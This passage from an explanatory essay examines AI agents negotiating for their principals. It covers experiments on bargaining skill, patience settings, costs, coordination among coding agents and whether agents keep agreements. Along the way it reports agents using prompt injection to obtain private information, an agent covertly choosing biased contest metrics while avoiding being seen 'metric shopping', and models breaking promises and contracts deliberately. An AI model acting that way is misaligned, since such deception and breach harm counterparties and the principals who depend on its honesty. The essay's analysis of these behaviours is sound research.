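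The agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder, as Anthropic acknowledges. Anthropic published no honesty ratings, so some of the price gap could also reflect successful bluffing. Instructions to negotiate aggressively explain little of the gap. Sellers who asked their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for those prices, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive agents paid no less than other buyers.

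The company repeated the comparison under closer control in the book exchange it published in September 2026. According to Clubic, 201 employees took part. Half the agents were told to be "ruthless", and the other half also had to try to ensure that everyone went home with a book. These more considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. A ruthless agent scored 0.02 points more than a considerate one, and an agent on Opus scored 0.12 points more than one on Haiku.

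The score was based on Claude's own ranking of the books for each person. That ranking was often wrong, so some of Opus's extra points were presumably for books the person did not prefer.

### Instructions that do matter

These results suggest that a principal should worry about the model rather than the prompt, but a much larger competition suggests that the prompt matters too. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so any difference in skill came from the instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The chair negotiation was only about price, while the lease and the job offer had several terms that the parties could trade against each other. The paper reports 253 participants and more than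 120,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, give the later totals as 286 and 182,812.

A language model rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more points. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents claimed more, so warmth seems to have helped by preventing breakdowns. Participants chose their own style, so those who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

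The competition also rewarded methods that would make no sense between people, such as prompt injection, in which a message contains text that the other agent treats as an instruction. Clubic reports that Michelle Vaccaro told the Financial Times that one of the most effective agents used prompt injection to obtain private information. This method doesn't fit the honesty scale well, because the attacker may state nothing false and relies less on the victim believing a claim than on it following an instruction.

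In their own experiments, Liang and Xu found an instruction that had a much larger effect than tone. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns making offers on a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The prompts told both agents how patient each side was by giving a discount factor for each. With a factor of 0.9, delaying a deal by one round reduces its value to 90 percent, and with 0.4 to 40 percent.

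Ariel Rubinstein's classic model of alternating offers shows why this should matter. Leave the private information aside, and say the buyer moves first. It need offer the seller only what the seller could get by refusing, waiting one round and making the next offer itself. Let *x* be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, *y* the seller's share when the seller proposes, and *b* and *s* the two discount factors. Then

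*x = 1 − sy* and *y = 1 − bx*, so *x = (1 − s) / (1 − bs)*

If the buyer's factor is 0.9 and the seller's is 0.4, the buyer gets 0.6/0.64, or 94 percent. If the factors are swapped, the buyer gets 0.1/0.64, or 16 percent.

In the experiments, announced patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the design produced. The design included contrasts as large as 0.9 against 0.4, which allowed patience to have a large effect. Liang and Xu conclude that the patience written into an agent's prompt need not match the principal's real cost of waiting, so a firm can choose the setting that earns it the most, and that the best choice depends on the role and the model.

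A principal who needs the goods tomorrow could have her agent bargain as though she had all month. If the agent only turns down offers, it never writes anything false, although its conduct misrepresents her. But the experimenters gave Liang and Xu's agents both discount factors as facts. Outside the laboratory, the other side would have to guess how patient she is, and might not believe a show of patience. The 90 percent figure therefore measures how valuable a reputation for patience is to a party that already has one.

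How the surplus was split also depended on the provider. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers took an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Overall ability did not predict who would win. Qwen's flagship, a highly capable model, kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to the other companies' flagships. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model had a small edge. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 percent.

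Ability mattered more for avoiding blunders. The prompts told agents to reject contracts that would lose them money, but the weakest tier of models still agreed to contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6 percent, and the flagship models never did. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. The same kind of check would have protected the untrained grocery buyers.

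### Whether a simulated agreement avoids all this

If agents exchange no messages, they can't lie to each other in conversation, and the weaker negotiator loses nothing by haggling badly. This argument is at its strongest in the grocery trials. The seller of rice never needs more than $2.10, and the buyer can always pay at least that. Both agents know these ranges even when neither knows the other's exact limit, so each could privately settle on $2.10, and every trial would end in a deal that neither side had reason to refuse. At that price, each side would get half the surplus on average. Exchanging messages in those trials could only move money from one principal to the other or occasionally lose the deal.

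That result depends on ranges that meet without overlapping. If the seller's minimum could be as high as $2.50, a fixed price of $2.10 would miss some worthwhile sales, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would rule out a perfect substitute. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that when both sides knew both reservation prices, every model's average price differed from an even split by no more than 7 percent of the surplus. In that case, talking led to nearly the same price as a simulation would have. The dishonesty these researchers measured arose when agents lacked some of the facts, and an agent that simulates an agreement lacks the same facts.

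An agent that simulates an agreement has to estimate the other side's preferences, and the other side can influence those estimates in advance. Suppose the agents in the meeting example do not talk, but each estimates the other principal's preferences from a shared calendar. If B enters a dummy appointment at 10:00 the night before, the simulation moves the meeting to 11:00, just as a false message would have done if A had believed it.

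The same thing can happen with a price. Say a seller would accept $100 for a desk and a buyer would pay $140, so the simulated price is the midpoint, $120. If the seller's public record makes her minimum look like $120, both agents arrive at $130. Every dollar she adds to her apparent minimum raises the price by 50 cents, until that minimum passes $140 and the simulation produces no deal.

Manipulating a record is harder in some ways than lying in a message. A liar can fit each claim to the listener, but every buyer can see a listing, and a minimum that gets $130 from one buyer will put off another who can pay only $115. Faking a record may also cost the seller money. To appear never to accept less than $120, she may have to turn down several offers of $110 that she would have liked to take. But B gives up nothing by entering the dummy appointment. An agent should therefore give more weight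 to conduct that required a sacrifice than to entries the other side could make without one.

An agent can also compare sources that overlap. The scout's lies in Anthropic's test were detectable because honest reports contained some of the same information. A buyer's agent can estimate the seller's minimum by comparing her past sales, the prices of similar desks and a third party's valuation. If it relies only on the seller's listing, it is no better protected than an agent that believes what she writes.

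A party can also try to influence the rule that turns the estimates into an agreement. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to settle the conflict by a contest of speed or performance. The agent working in Rust chose measures that looked neutral but were likely to favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The others accepted the contest, lost and gave way. If the agents had been simulating an agreement, the choice between Nash's product and the sum of gains could have introduced a similar bias, even though both rules are defensible.

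Simulated agreement does not eliminate unequal skill either, because some agents estimate better than others. The employees in Project Deal could not tell that a weaker model had cost them money, even though they could read what their agents had agreed. A principal whose agent simulated an agreement would have less evidence, because there would be no negotiation transcript in which she or an auditor could later find a false claim or a needless concession. To check the agreement, she would need her agent to record the estimates it used and their sources.

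## What negotiating costs and when it is worth it

In the meeting example, a believable message about B's conflict raises the total surplus by 3 if B would otherwise have accepted 10:00, and by 12 if the two principals would otherwise have missed each other. The message is worth sending only if that gain exceeds the resources used to send it.

Negotiating has five drawbacks. It uses tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge for language models, and it delays the deal. Each agent gives away private information and exposes itself to manipulation by reading what the other writes. The agents may also need their principals' attention. Simulating an agreement has some of these drawbacks too, so only the difference matters when choosing between the two methods. Using tokens, time and attention leaves the principals worse off as a pair, whereas disclosure and manipulation mostly move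 money from one principal to the other.

### Tokens and money

A short negotiation costs very little money. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) reports that 1,053 dialogues between agents of different organisations cost $9.36 in total, or just under a cent each. The material came from templates, and negotiations over a real contract would presumably run longer.

In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, the three main models spent roughly 70 to 80 percent of their output tokens on hidden reasoning, which the other side never sees. An agent that simulates an agreement instead of negotiating would still need to do most of that reasoning, but it would avoid rereading the conversation. If each round adds 200 tokens and the agent rereads the whole exchange every time, it will have read 11,000 tokens by the end of the tenth round, for an exchange of only 2,000 tokens. Some providers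 store repeated text, which makes rereading cheaper.

Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, measured what the reasoning buys. Two copies of a model played three games: dividing items that each valued differently, matching the layout of two grids when each could see only its own, and choosing what to keep on a sinking balloon. The score, out of 100, combined how often the models kept to the rules with how good the result was for the pair. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5's average rose from 61.1 to 92.5, and its cost rose to almost four times what it had been. (The abstract speaks of an increase of nearly 400 percent, which would make it almost five times.)

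The extra reasoning was not always worthwhile. GPT-5-mini scored 90.5 with reasoning, and Hakimov and colleagues rate it the most cost-efficient of the commercial models. Claude 4 scored 90.1 without reasoning when it divided items in English, and reasoning added only about four points. Reasoning raised Qwen-3's overall score by 56 points, but Qwen-3 used almost four times as many tokens as the other models. About 60 percent of its sampled reasoning traces repeated the same step at least three times.

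### What messages buy in teams of coding agents

Programming offers better evidence on the value of messages, because tests can show whether two agents' work fits together. In Khatua, Zhu and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026), two agents add different features to the same program. Each works in its own copy and can message the other at any time. The agents used up to 20 percent of their steps on messages, which reduced clashes between edits but did not significantly raise the share of tasks in which both features worked. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 percent of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features.

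Khatua and colleagues attribute this to what the agents discussed. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully but still failed because they had never discussed the values their code would use. Edits also clashed less often when agents planned early. The rate was 29.4 percent when an agent's first message contained a plan and 51.5 percent when it did not.

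Those agents knew they had a teammate. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose principals make separate requests and may not know of each other. For example, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to case while another wants it in descending order. In "contradictory" tasks, the obvious ways of meeting the two requests clash, but a single design can satisfy both. In "complementary" tasks, the agents have to agree on how their parts connect. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and its token use relative to one agent that handles both requests.

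| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Cost | Complementary: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent handles both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Second agent starts from the first one's finished work | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| At the same time, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| At the same time, aware but unable to write | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| At the same time, free messaging | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
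| At the same time, messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |

On contradictory tasks, letting the agents message freely cost a quarter more than only making them aware of each other, and brought no visible benefit. The results are clearer for six other combinations of model and software, because Mediratta and colleagues ran them on more tasks. With these combinations, messaging raised average success on contradictory tasks from 19 to 24 percent, and raised cost from 0.99 to 1.30 times what one agent spends on handling both requests. Each additional success therefore cost about six times the single-agent amount. On complementary tasks, success rose from 58 to 66 percent and cost from 1.04 to 1.18, so each additional success cost less than twice the single-agent amount.

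The improvement that added the fewest tokens involved no messages. One agent started from the other's finished work, so it could see what the other principal had wanted. Success on contradictory tasks rose from 16 to 54 percent, with almost the same number of tokens. But the agents then have to take turns, so an agent in a group of a hundred might have to wait for 99 others.

Talking also takes more work as the group grows. Two agents form one pair, but eight form 28 and sixteen form 120. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents and found that direct messages at first grew nearly with the square of the team's size. Much of this growth came from an early round of introductions, and it levelled off in the largest teams, which turned to broadcasting. Shared files cut output tokens by about 42 percent in teams of eight when the agents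 had to piece together a specification, but added to the work when the task was a chain of separate steps. A shared record can therefore save work when agents would otherwise need many separate conversations.

Sometimes agents that talk to each other use about as many tokens per result as agents that work separately. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories where the separate agents had been told to look. Within those directories, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

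### Delay

The agents in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the available surplus, ignoring delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. After Liang and Xu reduced the value of late deals using the discount factors in the prompts, the agents' share of the surplus fell to 66.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for ideal bargainers.

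Better models haggled for longer, so they ended up with about the same share of the surplus as weaker ones. The flagship models captured 98.9 percent of the surplus and the weakest tier 91.0 percent, but both kept about 65 percent after discounting for delay.

Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test. Software completes a round in a few seconds, and hardly any principal would lose a tenth of a deal's value in that time. Significant delays come from slow connections, human review and approval procedures. A deal may fall through if a single round has to wait for a manager to return from holiday, even though ten uninterrupted rounds might cause no noticeable loss.

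### Disclosure, manipulation and attention

A buyer who admits that she would pay $140 for a desk may end up paying $138 instead of $120. The seller gains the $18 she loses, so the pair is no worse off, but her agent has a good reason not to reveal her limit. Refusals also reveal information, since a seller can estimate her limit from the offers she turns down and use the estimate next time. Some disclosures reveal less than others. For example, B can say that 10:00 is now worth only 2 without saying that its principal is seeing a doctor.

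The cost of manipulation is harder to estimate because it depends on whom the agent meets. Suppose one seller in twenty can talk a buyer's agent into overpaying by $40. Reading sellers' messages then costs the buyer an average of $2 per deal, more than 200 times the price of the dialogue. Anthropic writes that agents have had little exposure to senders who try to exploit them, because most applications test agents on carrying out users' requests.

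The principal's attention can easily be the largest cost. If her time is worth $30 an hour, a five-minute conversation with her agent costs $2.50, which would pay for about 280 of the template dialogues. An agent that simulates an agreement needs most of that conversation too, because it has to know her preferences. Negotiation can take more of her attention when the other side makes an unexpected proposal. For example, the seller might offer to include a lamp if she collects the desk today, and her agent must then either guess whether she would accept or interrupt her to ask.

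### A sale with and without negotiation

How much negotiation can add depends on how well the agents would do without it. Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each side knows only its own number.

If the agents exchange no messages, both can infer a price of 1/2 and trade at that price when neither principal would lose. The buyer's value is above 1/2 half the time and the seller's cost is below 1/2 half the time, so they trade in a quarter of cases. In those cases *v* averages 3/4 and *c* averages 1/4, so the average surplus is 1/2. The expected surplus is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

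For the negotiated sale, take a game that the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed. Each side makes one sealed offer, and if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade halfway between the two. In the game's linear equilibrium,

*bid = 2v/3 + 1/12* and *ask = 2c/3 + 1/4*

The buyer faces asks spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. A slightly higher bid wins her a few more sales, each worth *v* − bid, but it also raises the price of every sale she would have won anyway by half the increase. The two effects balance when *v* − bid = ½(bid − 1/4), which gives her formula. The seller's formula follows in the same way.

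With these offers, the parties trade whenever *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. Surpluses of size *d* occur with density 1 − *d*, so the expected surplus is

*∫ d(1 − d) dd, from 1/4 to 1, which equals 9/64*

If both sides knew both numbers and completed every worthwhile sale, the expected surplus would be 1/6. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, self-interested parties cannot reach that without a subsidy, and the highest expected surplus they can reach here is 9/64.

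Negotiation thus adds 9/64 − 8/64 = 1/64, so it is worthwhile only if the two sides' extra costs total less than that. The gain is small because sealed offers allow some trades that would not happen at a fixed price of 1/2, but prevent others that would. A buyer who values the item at 0.9 and a seller who values it at 0.6 cannot trade at 1/2, but with sealed offers they bid 0.68 and ask 0.65, so they trade. A buyer who values it at 0.55 and a seller who values it at 0.45 would trade at 1/2, but they bid 0.45 and ask 0.55, so they don't trade.

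If the values run from $0 to $1,000, the threshold is $15.63 per encounter, including encounters that end without a sale. That covers more than 1,500 one-cent dialogues, or about half an hour of the principals' time at $30 an hour. If the values run only to $10, the threshold is under 16 cents. A one-cent dialogue is still worth it, but twenty seconds of a principal's time would use up the whole gain.

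Delay also quickly reduces the advantage of negotiating. Negotiation is the better option only if the deal keeps more than 8/9 of its value after the wait. At a discount factor of 0.9 per round, one round of delay leaves almost no advantage, and two rounds produce a loss.

These figures assume that the agents infer the best possible price. At any other price *p*, they trade with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and the average surplus of a sale is still 1/2, so the expected surplus is *p*(1 − *p*)/2. The cost at which negotiation stops paying rises accordingly:

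| Inferred price | Expected surplus | Negotiation pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| 0.4 | 0.120 | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 0.105 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.096 |

A small error in the price hardly matters, since a price of 0.4 instead of 1/2 lowers the expected surplus by only 0.005. At 0.3, the expected surplus is 0.3 × 0.7 / 2 = 0.105, and the threshold is more than twice its value at 1/2. Disagreement about the price can lower the surplus as much as a bad price can. If the agents infer the same price of 1/2 only nine times in ten and otherwise fail to trade, the expected surplus drops to 0.1125 and the threshold rises to 0.028.

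A bad inferred price also makes the principals disagree about whether to negotiate. At a price of 0.3, the buyer's expected gain is 0.0735 and the seller's is 0.0315. With sealed offers, each expects to gain 0.0703. The buyer would therefore rather keep the inferred price even if negotiating were free, although negotiating would increase their combined expected gain. This disagreement matters for any rule about who may reopen a simulated agreement.

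Negotiation is worth more when both agents are honest. If they reported their true numbers and split the difference, they would get the full 1/6, and negotiating would be worthwhile at any cost up to 1/24, or $41.67 on the $1,000 scale. Agents that bargain badly could get less than 9/64, and might then do better to take the inferred price even if negotiating were free.

### Choosing a method by its cost

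The sale example compares two methods, but there are others. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general way of choosing among them. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should act on the agreements they would reach under fair conditions. Working out those agreements takes time and effort, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to approximate them with whatever method best balances accuracy against effort.

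Agreement-based methods range from real bargaining among the people affected, through simulated bargaining, to reusing the stored results of earlier bargains. Each can settle a single case, how much weight each person's welfare should carry, or a simple rule for many similar cases. A citizens' assembly discussing one policy takes a lot of effort, while a system that applies a ready-made rule such as "don't open other people's files" takes little. Universalization, which asks what would happen if everybody acted on a proposed rule, falls in between.

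To choose a method *m*, which leads to some arrangement, the system maximises

*E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C]*

Each Δ*u* is one party's gain from the arrangement over no cooperation, so the first part is Nash's product. *C* measures the resources the method uses, including computation, storage for rules and the effort of getting information from people. *E* is the average over what the system doesn't know. A method with a high *C* is worth using if what it reveals raises the expected product by more than *C*.

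Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. The main test used 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In one, the agent could open an unreachable colleague's file to save a $1 million grant application that would benefit the research group. The correct answer was yes in "hard" cases like this one, because the colleague would have agreed. In the "easy" cases, breaking the rule did serious harm for a small benefit, and the correct answer was no.

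The experiment compared four prompts. One asked only for a verdict, and the others told the model to apply simple rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between the two according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. All four did almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard ones, the rules prompt used few tokens and did badly, while simulated negotiation was nearly always right but used the most tokens. The prompt that let the model choose came between them in both accuracy and token use, and seemed to help most with o4-mini, the smallest model. The verdict-only prompt used few tokens and was fairly accurate, though less so on the hard cases.

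None of the prompts let the model ask anyone. The stories made the absent person unreachable, and the fourth prompt offered only rules or simulation, so the experiment can't show when real negotiation is worth doing. It is also a weak test of whether the simulations were accurate, because the researchers set the correct answers by asking what would benefit everyone, and the simulation prompt told the models to look for that. Nobody checked whether people in the colleague's position would have agreed.

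### Subtracting a cost from a product

Another problem with the formula is that its answer depends on the units. Suppose two parties would gain $400 each from a simulated agreement that costs almost nothing, and $500 each from a negotiated one that costs $300 in total. In dollars, simulation scores 400 × 400 = 160,000 and negotiation scores 500 × 500 − 300 = 249,700, so the system should negotiate. In thousands of dollars, the scores are 0.16 and 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so it should simulate. Because the gains are multiplied together, switching to thousands divides their product by a million but the cost by only a thousand.

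A simple repair is to subtract each party's cost *c* from that party's own gain before multiplying:

*E[Δu₁ − c₁] × E[Δu₂ − c₂] × … × E[Δuₙ − cₙ]*

If the parties split the $300 cost equally, negotiation scores 350 × 350 = 122,500, which is less than 160,000. In thousands of dollars, the scores are 0.1225 and 0.16. Any change of unit now multiplies both scores by the same number, so the choice stays the same. Not negotiating is also the sensible choice, since negotiation would add $200 at a cost of $300.

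The system has to average each party's gains before multiplying the two averages. If talks fail and both parties are left with only their negotiating costs, both gains are negative and their product is positive. For the same reason, before multiplying, the system should also discard any method that leaves either party with an expected loss.

In the sale, the repaired formula gives the same threshold as before when the inferred price is 1/2 and the parties share the costs equally. Each expects 8/128 from the inferred price and 9/128 from negotiating, so negotiation is better if it costs each of them less than 1/128, or 1/64 together. At a price of 0.3, negotiation is better under the formula up to a joint cost of about 0.044, compared with 0.036 using total surplus alone, because Nash's product is also higher when the division is more even. Levine and colleagues offer their formula as one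 possible way of making the framework precise, and the repair does not change the rest of the framework.

### Whether bargaining will become nearly free

Some economists expect these costs to fall so far that the choice hardly matters. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could dramatically reduce the costs of using markets. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who used the costs of finding partners, agreeing terms and checking compliance to explain much of how firms are organised. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could do this work "at very low marginal cost". Because an agent doesn't use up a person's time, it can hold many negotiations at once and start them early, for example by discussing a summer rental a year and a half ahead.

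This is plausible for money and delay. A dialogue that costs a cent is already nearly free, and taking ten rounds does little harm to a deal that the agents start discussing months in advance. But Mediratta and colleagues' coding agents show that even a cheap communication channel may not be worth having if the agents don't use it well.

Competition could also keep spending high. Shahidi and colleagues note that if an agent performs better with more computing power, prices could rise with the stakes. Suppose two agents bargain over $100, and each side's share of the money equals its share of the total spent on computing. If the seller spends *y*, the buyer does best by spending the *x* that maximises 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. When both sides reason this way, each spends $25, so together they spend half of the $100 to reach the even split they could have had without spending anything. Cheaper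 computing would not help, because both would buy more of it. Real bargaining is surely less sensitive to spending than this, and Shahidi and colleagues expect the benefit of extra computing to tail off.

When messages take little effort to send, the people receiving them can end up with much more work. Shahidi and colleagues point to employers who receive floods of job applications now that AI makes them easy to write. Someone selling a desk could likewise get 500 opening offers from agents that lose nothing by trying. One remedy is to charge for contact, as the internet company Cloudflare lets websites do with automated visitors. A small fee for opening a negotiation would discourage frivolous offers, but serious negotiators would also need to gain more from a deal to make negotiating worthwhile.

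The principal's attention is likely to remain scarce. Shahidi and colleagues note that a person selling a home mainly cares about price and speed, while a buyer cares about schools, noise, light, commuting and much else. The buyer may be unable to state all her preferences, and her agent may misunderstand the ones she states. The agent also has to learn when to act alone and when to ask her. Agents may get better at inferring preferences from what people do, but the same inferences can reveal private information. Shahidi and colleagues warn that someone's vitamin purchases could suggest a pregnancy and lead to a lower salary offer.

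Negotiating can't secure every shared gain, even when it is free. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with machines. Each firm saves on wages, but the workers it dismisses then buy less from every firm, and it bears only a small part of the lost sales. The firms could all do better by agreeing to automate less. In the model they fail to do so even when negotiating costs nothing, because each firm would still gain by automating, no matter what the others promised.

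## Whether agreements are kept

The parties to a small sale may gain by breaking their agreement, like the firms that would automate regardless of what they had promised. Suppose A's principal pays $120 today for a desk that B's principal will deliver on Friday, and on Thursday another buyer offers $140. B's principal now gains by keeping the $120 and selling the desk to the other buyer, even though neither agent lied in reaching the agreement.

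If the agents settled the sale by message, they left a record that a court can read. A marketplace can also hold the money until the desk arrives, and a program can release the payment automatically. If the agents simulated the agreement, each has only its own belief about the terms, and B can later claim that it inferred delivery within the month. An agent could save a dated note of its simulation, but the note would show only what one side thought. If both agents filed matching notes with the marketplace before acting, a third party would have something to enforce, but filing them would be close to exchanging an offer and an acceptance.

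### Agreements that hold without enforcement

A record matters little when keeping the agreement is already each side's best move, as it usually is with a meeting time.

Parties that would gain from breaking an agreement may still keep it because they expect to meet again. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each round has a probability *δ* of being followed by another, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − *δ*) on average, and defecting now is worth 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cooperating is better if *δ* is above 1/2. This works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do, both will defect in it, so neither loses anything later by defecting in the round before,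 and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six language models, told to maximise their own points, played this game and three others in which self-interest works against the joint gain. The table gives their average payoffs on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

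| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 |
| Same partner, with an 80 percent chance of another round | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, whose recent record is visible | 0.32 |
| The same, with the records of the partner's earlier partners | 0.23 |
| A mediator to whom players can hand their move | 0.70 |
| An enforceable contract | 0.80 |

The contracts were payments that depended on how each player moved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a contract that makes a lone defector pay the other player more than 1 point makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. But one agent has to propose such a contract and the others have to accept it, so agents that only simulate an agreement cannot use one.

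Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller kind of reputation, so the gaps in the table come from how the models played. In their simulation of a population shifting towards the best-earning models, repetition, mediation and contracts all reached at least 0.99. But repetition is not dependable, since it mostly lowered cooperation in *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), another study of language-model agents. Reputation did poorly in *CoopEval*, which matters for agents that mostly deal with strangers.

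An agent may also keep its word because it is disposed to. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a publicly announced move in a one-round game and let them choose their actual move in private. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios, and most of them usually did so without acknowledging in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the experimenters wrote the promises, and a model may be more likely to break a promise it did not choose.

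In *When Agents Lie*, agents chose their own announcements and broke between 0 and 98.6 percent of them, depending on the model and the game. Breaking an announcement did not always hurt anyone. In one game, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, which gave each an incentive to order the expensive meal. Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98.4 percent of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, and they earned almost the highest payoff the group could share. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of this game but only 6 percent in the second, after seeing the results.

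When the researchers mixed models in one group, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gap in payoffs between the two kinds of model appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten rounds. An agent that keeps its word therefore needs a way to tell whether its partner will too.

Agents can also break promises because they are unable to keep them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines replies in which an agent promises something its deployment gives it no way to do. For example, an agent might promise to check on a delivery tomorrow when nothing will start it running again then. Neither a good disposition nor the prospect of future business would enable it to keep that promise.

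### A catering contract

Sajja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, studied agreements that take weeks to carry out. In their test, ContractSim, a customer and a caterer first negotiate a written contract for pizza, pasta and soup, with up to 50 rounds of messages. They then perform it over eleven weeks, with payments in odd weeks and deliveries in even ones. Ingredient prices can change, orders can arrive short and stock can spoil, but only the caterer sees these events. The parties cannot renegotiate.

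The researchers built three model contractors as standards of comparison. The complier earns as much as it can while meeting the contract's terms with a probability of at least 95 percent. The exploiter earns as much as it can against a complier, which for a caterer means collecting the payments and cooking nothing. The conditional complier behaves like the complier until it sees the other side break the contract, and then stops paying or delivering. The researchers define a contract's value to a party as what that party would earn on average if both sides were conditional compliers.

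Three language models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, negotiated in every pairing and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When outcomes did not depend on chance, their contracts were fairly efficient. Two of the six environments had high uncertainty. In one of these, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. In the other, seven pairings did. A simple program that started with a high demand and gradually lowered it found better contracts than the models did.

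None of the models' contracts included clauses for when something went wrong, such as moving a missed delivery to the following week. When prompted to consider such clauses, the models added some, but this did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

To separate keeping a contract from drafting one, Sajja and colleagues gave 180 prepared contracts to agents that had not negotiated them, and told the agents to maximise their own utility. The table shows how the models performed as caterers when the customer was a conditional complier.

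| Caterer | Games with an unprovoked breach | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42% | $53.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | $54.70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16% | $40.70 |
| Conditional complier | 3% | $49.00 |

The conditional complier's 3 percent is due to bad luck, such as too few tomatoes arriving. One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then chose to stop.

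As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the final payment once it had all the food. The caterer can respond to a missed payment only by stopping deliveries, which is no longer possible after the last delivery in week 10. A customer who skipped only the last of six payments would comply on 83 percent of its turns, almost exactly GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. The breaches were profitable, leaving GPT-5.6 Sol with $366 in food and unspent budget, compared with $344 for a conditional complier. If the last payment came before the last delivery, the caterer could keep the money without delivering, so a third party would have to hold it.

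The models broke contracts about as often when the terms could be met 95 percent of the time as when they could be met 55 percent of the time, so difficulty does not explain these breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 94 percent of customers' breaches and 56 percent of caterers' breaches as deliberate.

Agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and role. Two additions to the prompt reduced this to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. One was an instruction to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that the agent would not be forced to. The other was a warning that the agent might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one, although each game was separate.

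With both instructions added, customers' earnings fell towards those of a conditional complier, so they lost roughly what they had gained by cheating. Caterers earned well below that level, which suggests that the models are not yet good at making a profit within the terms. A principal who is certain that the other agent will comply would do better without either instruction. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable compliance will need real institutional incentives.

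### Promises and contracts on a coloured board

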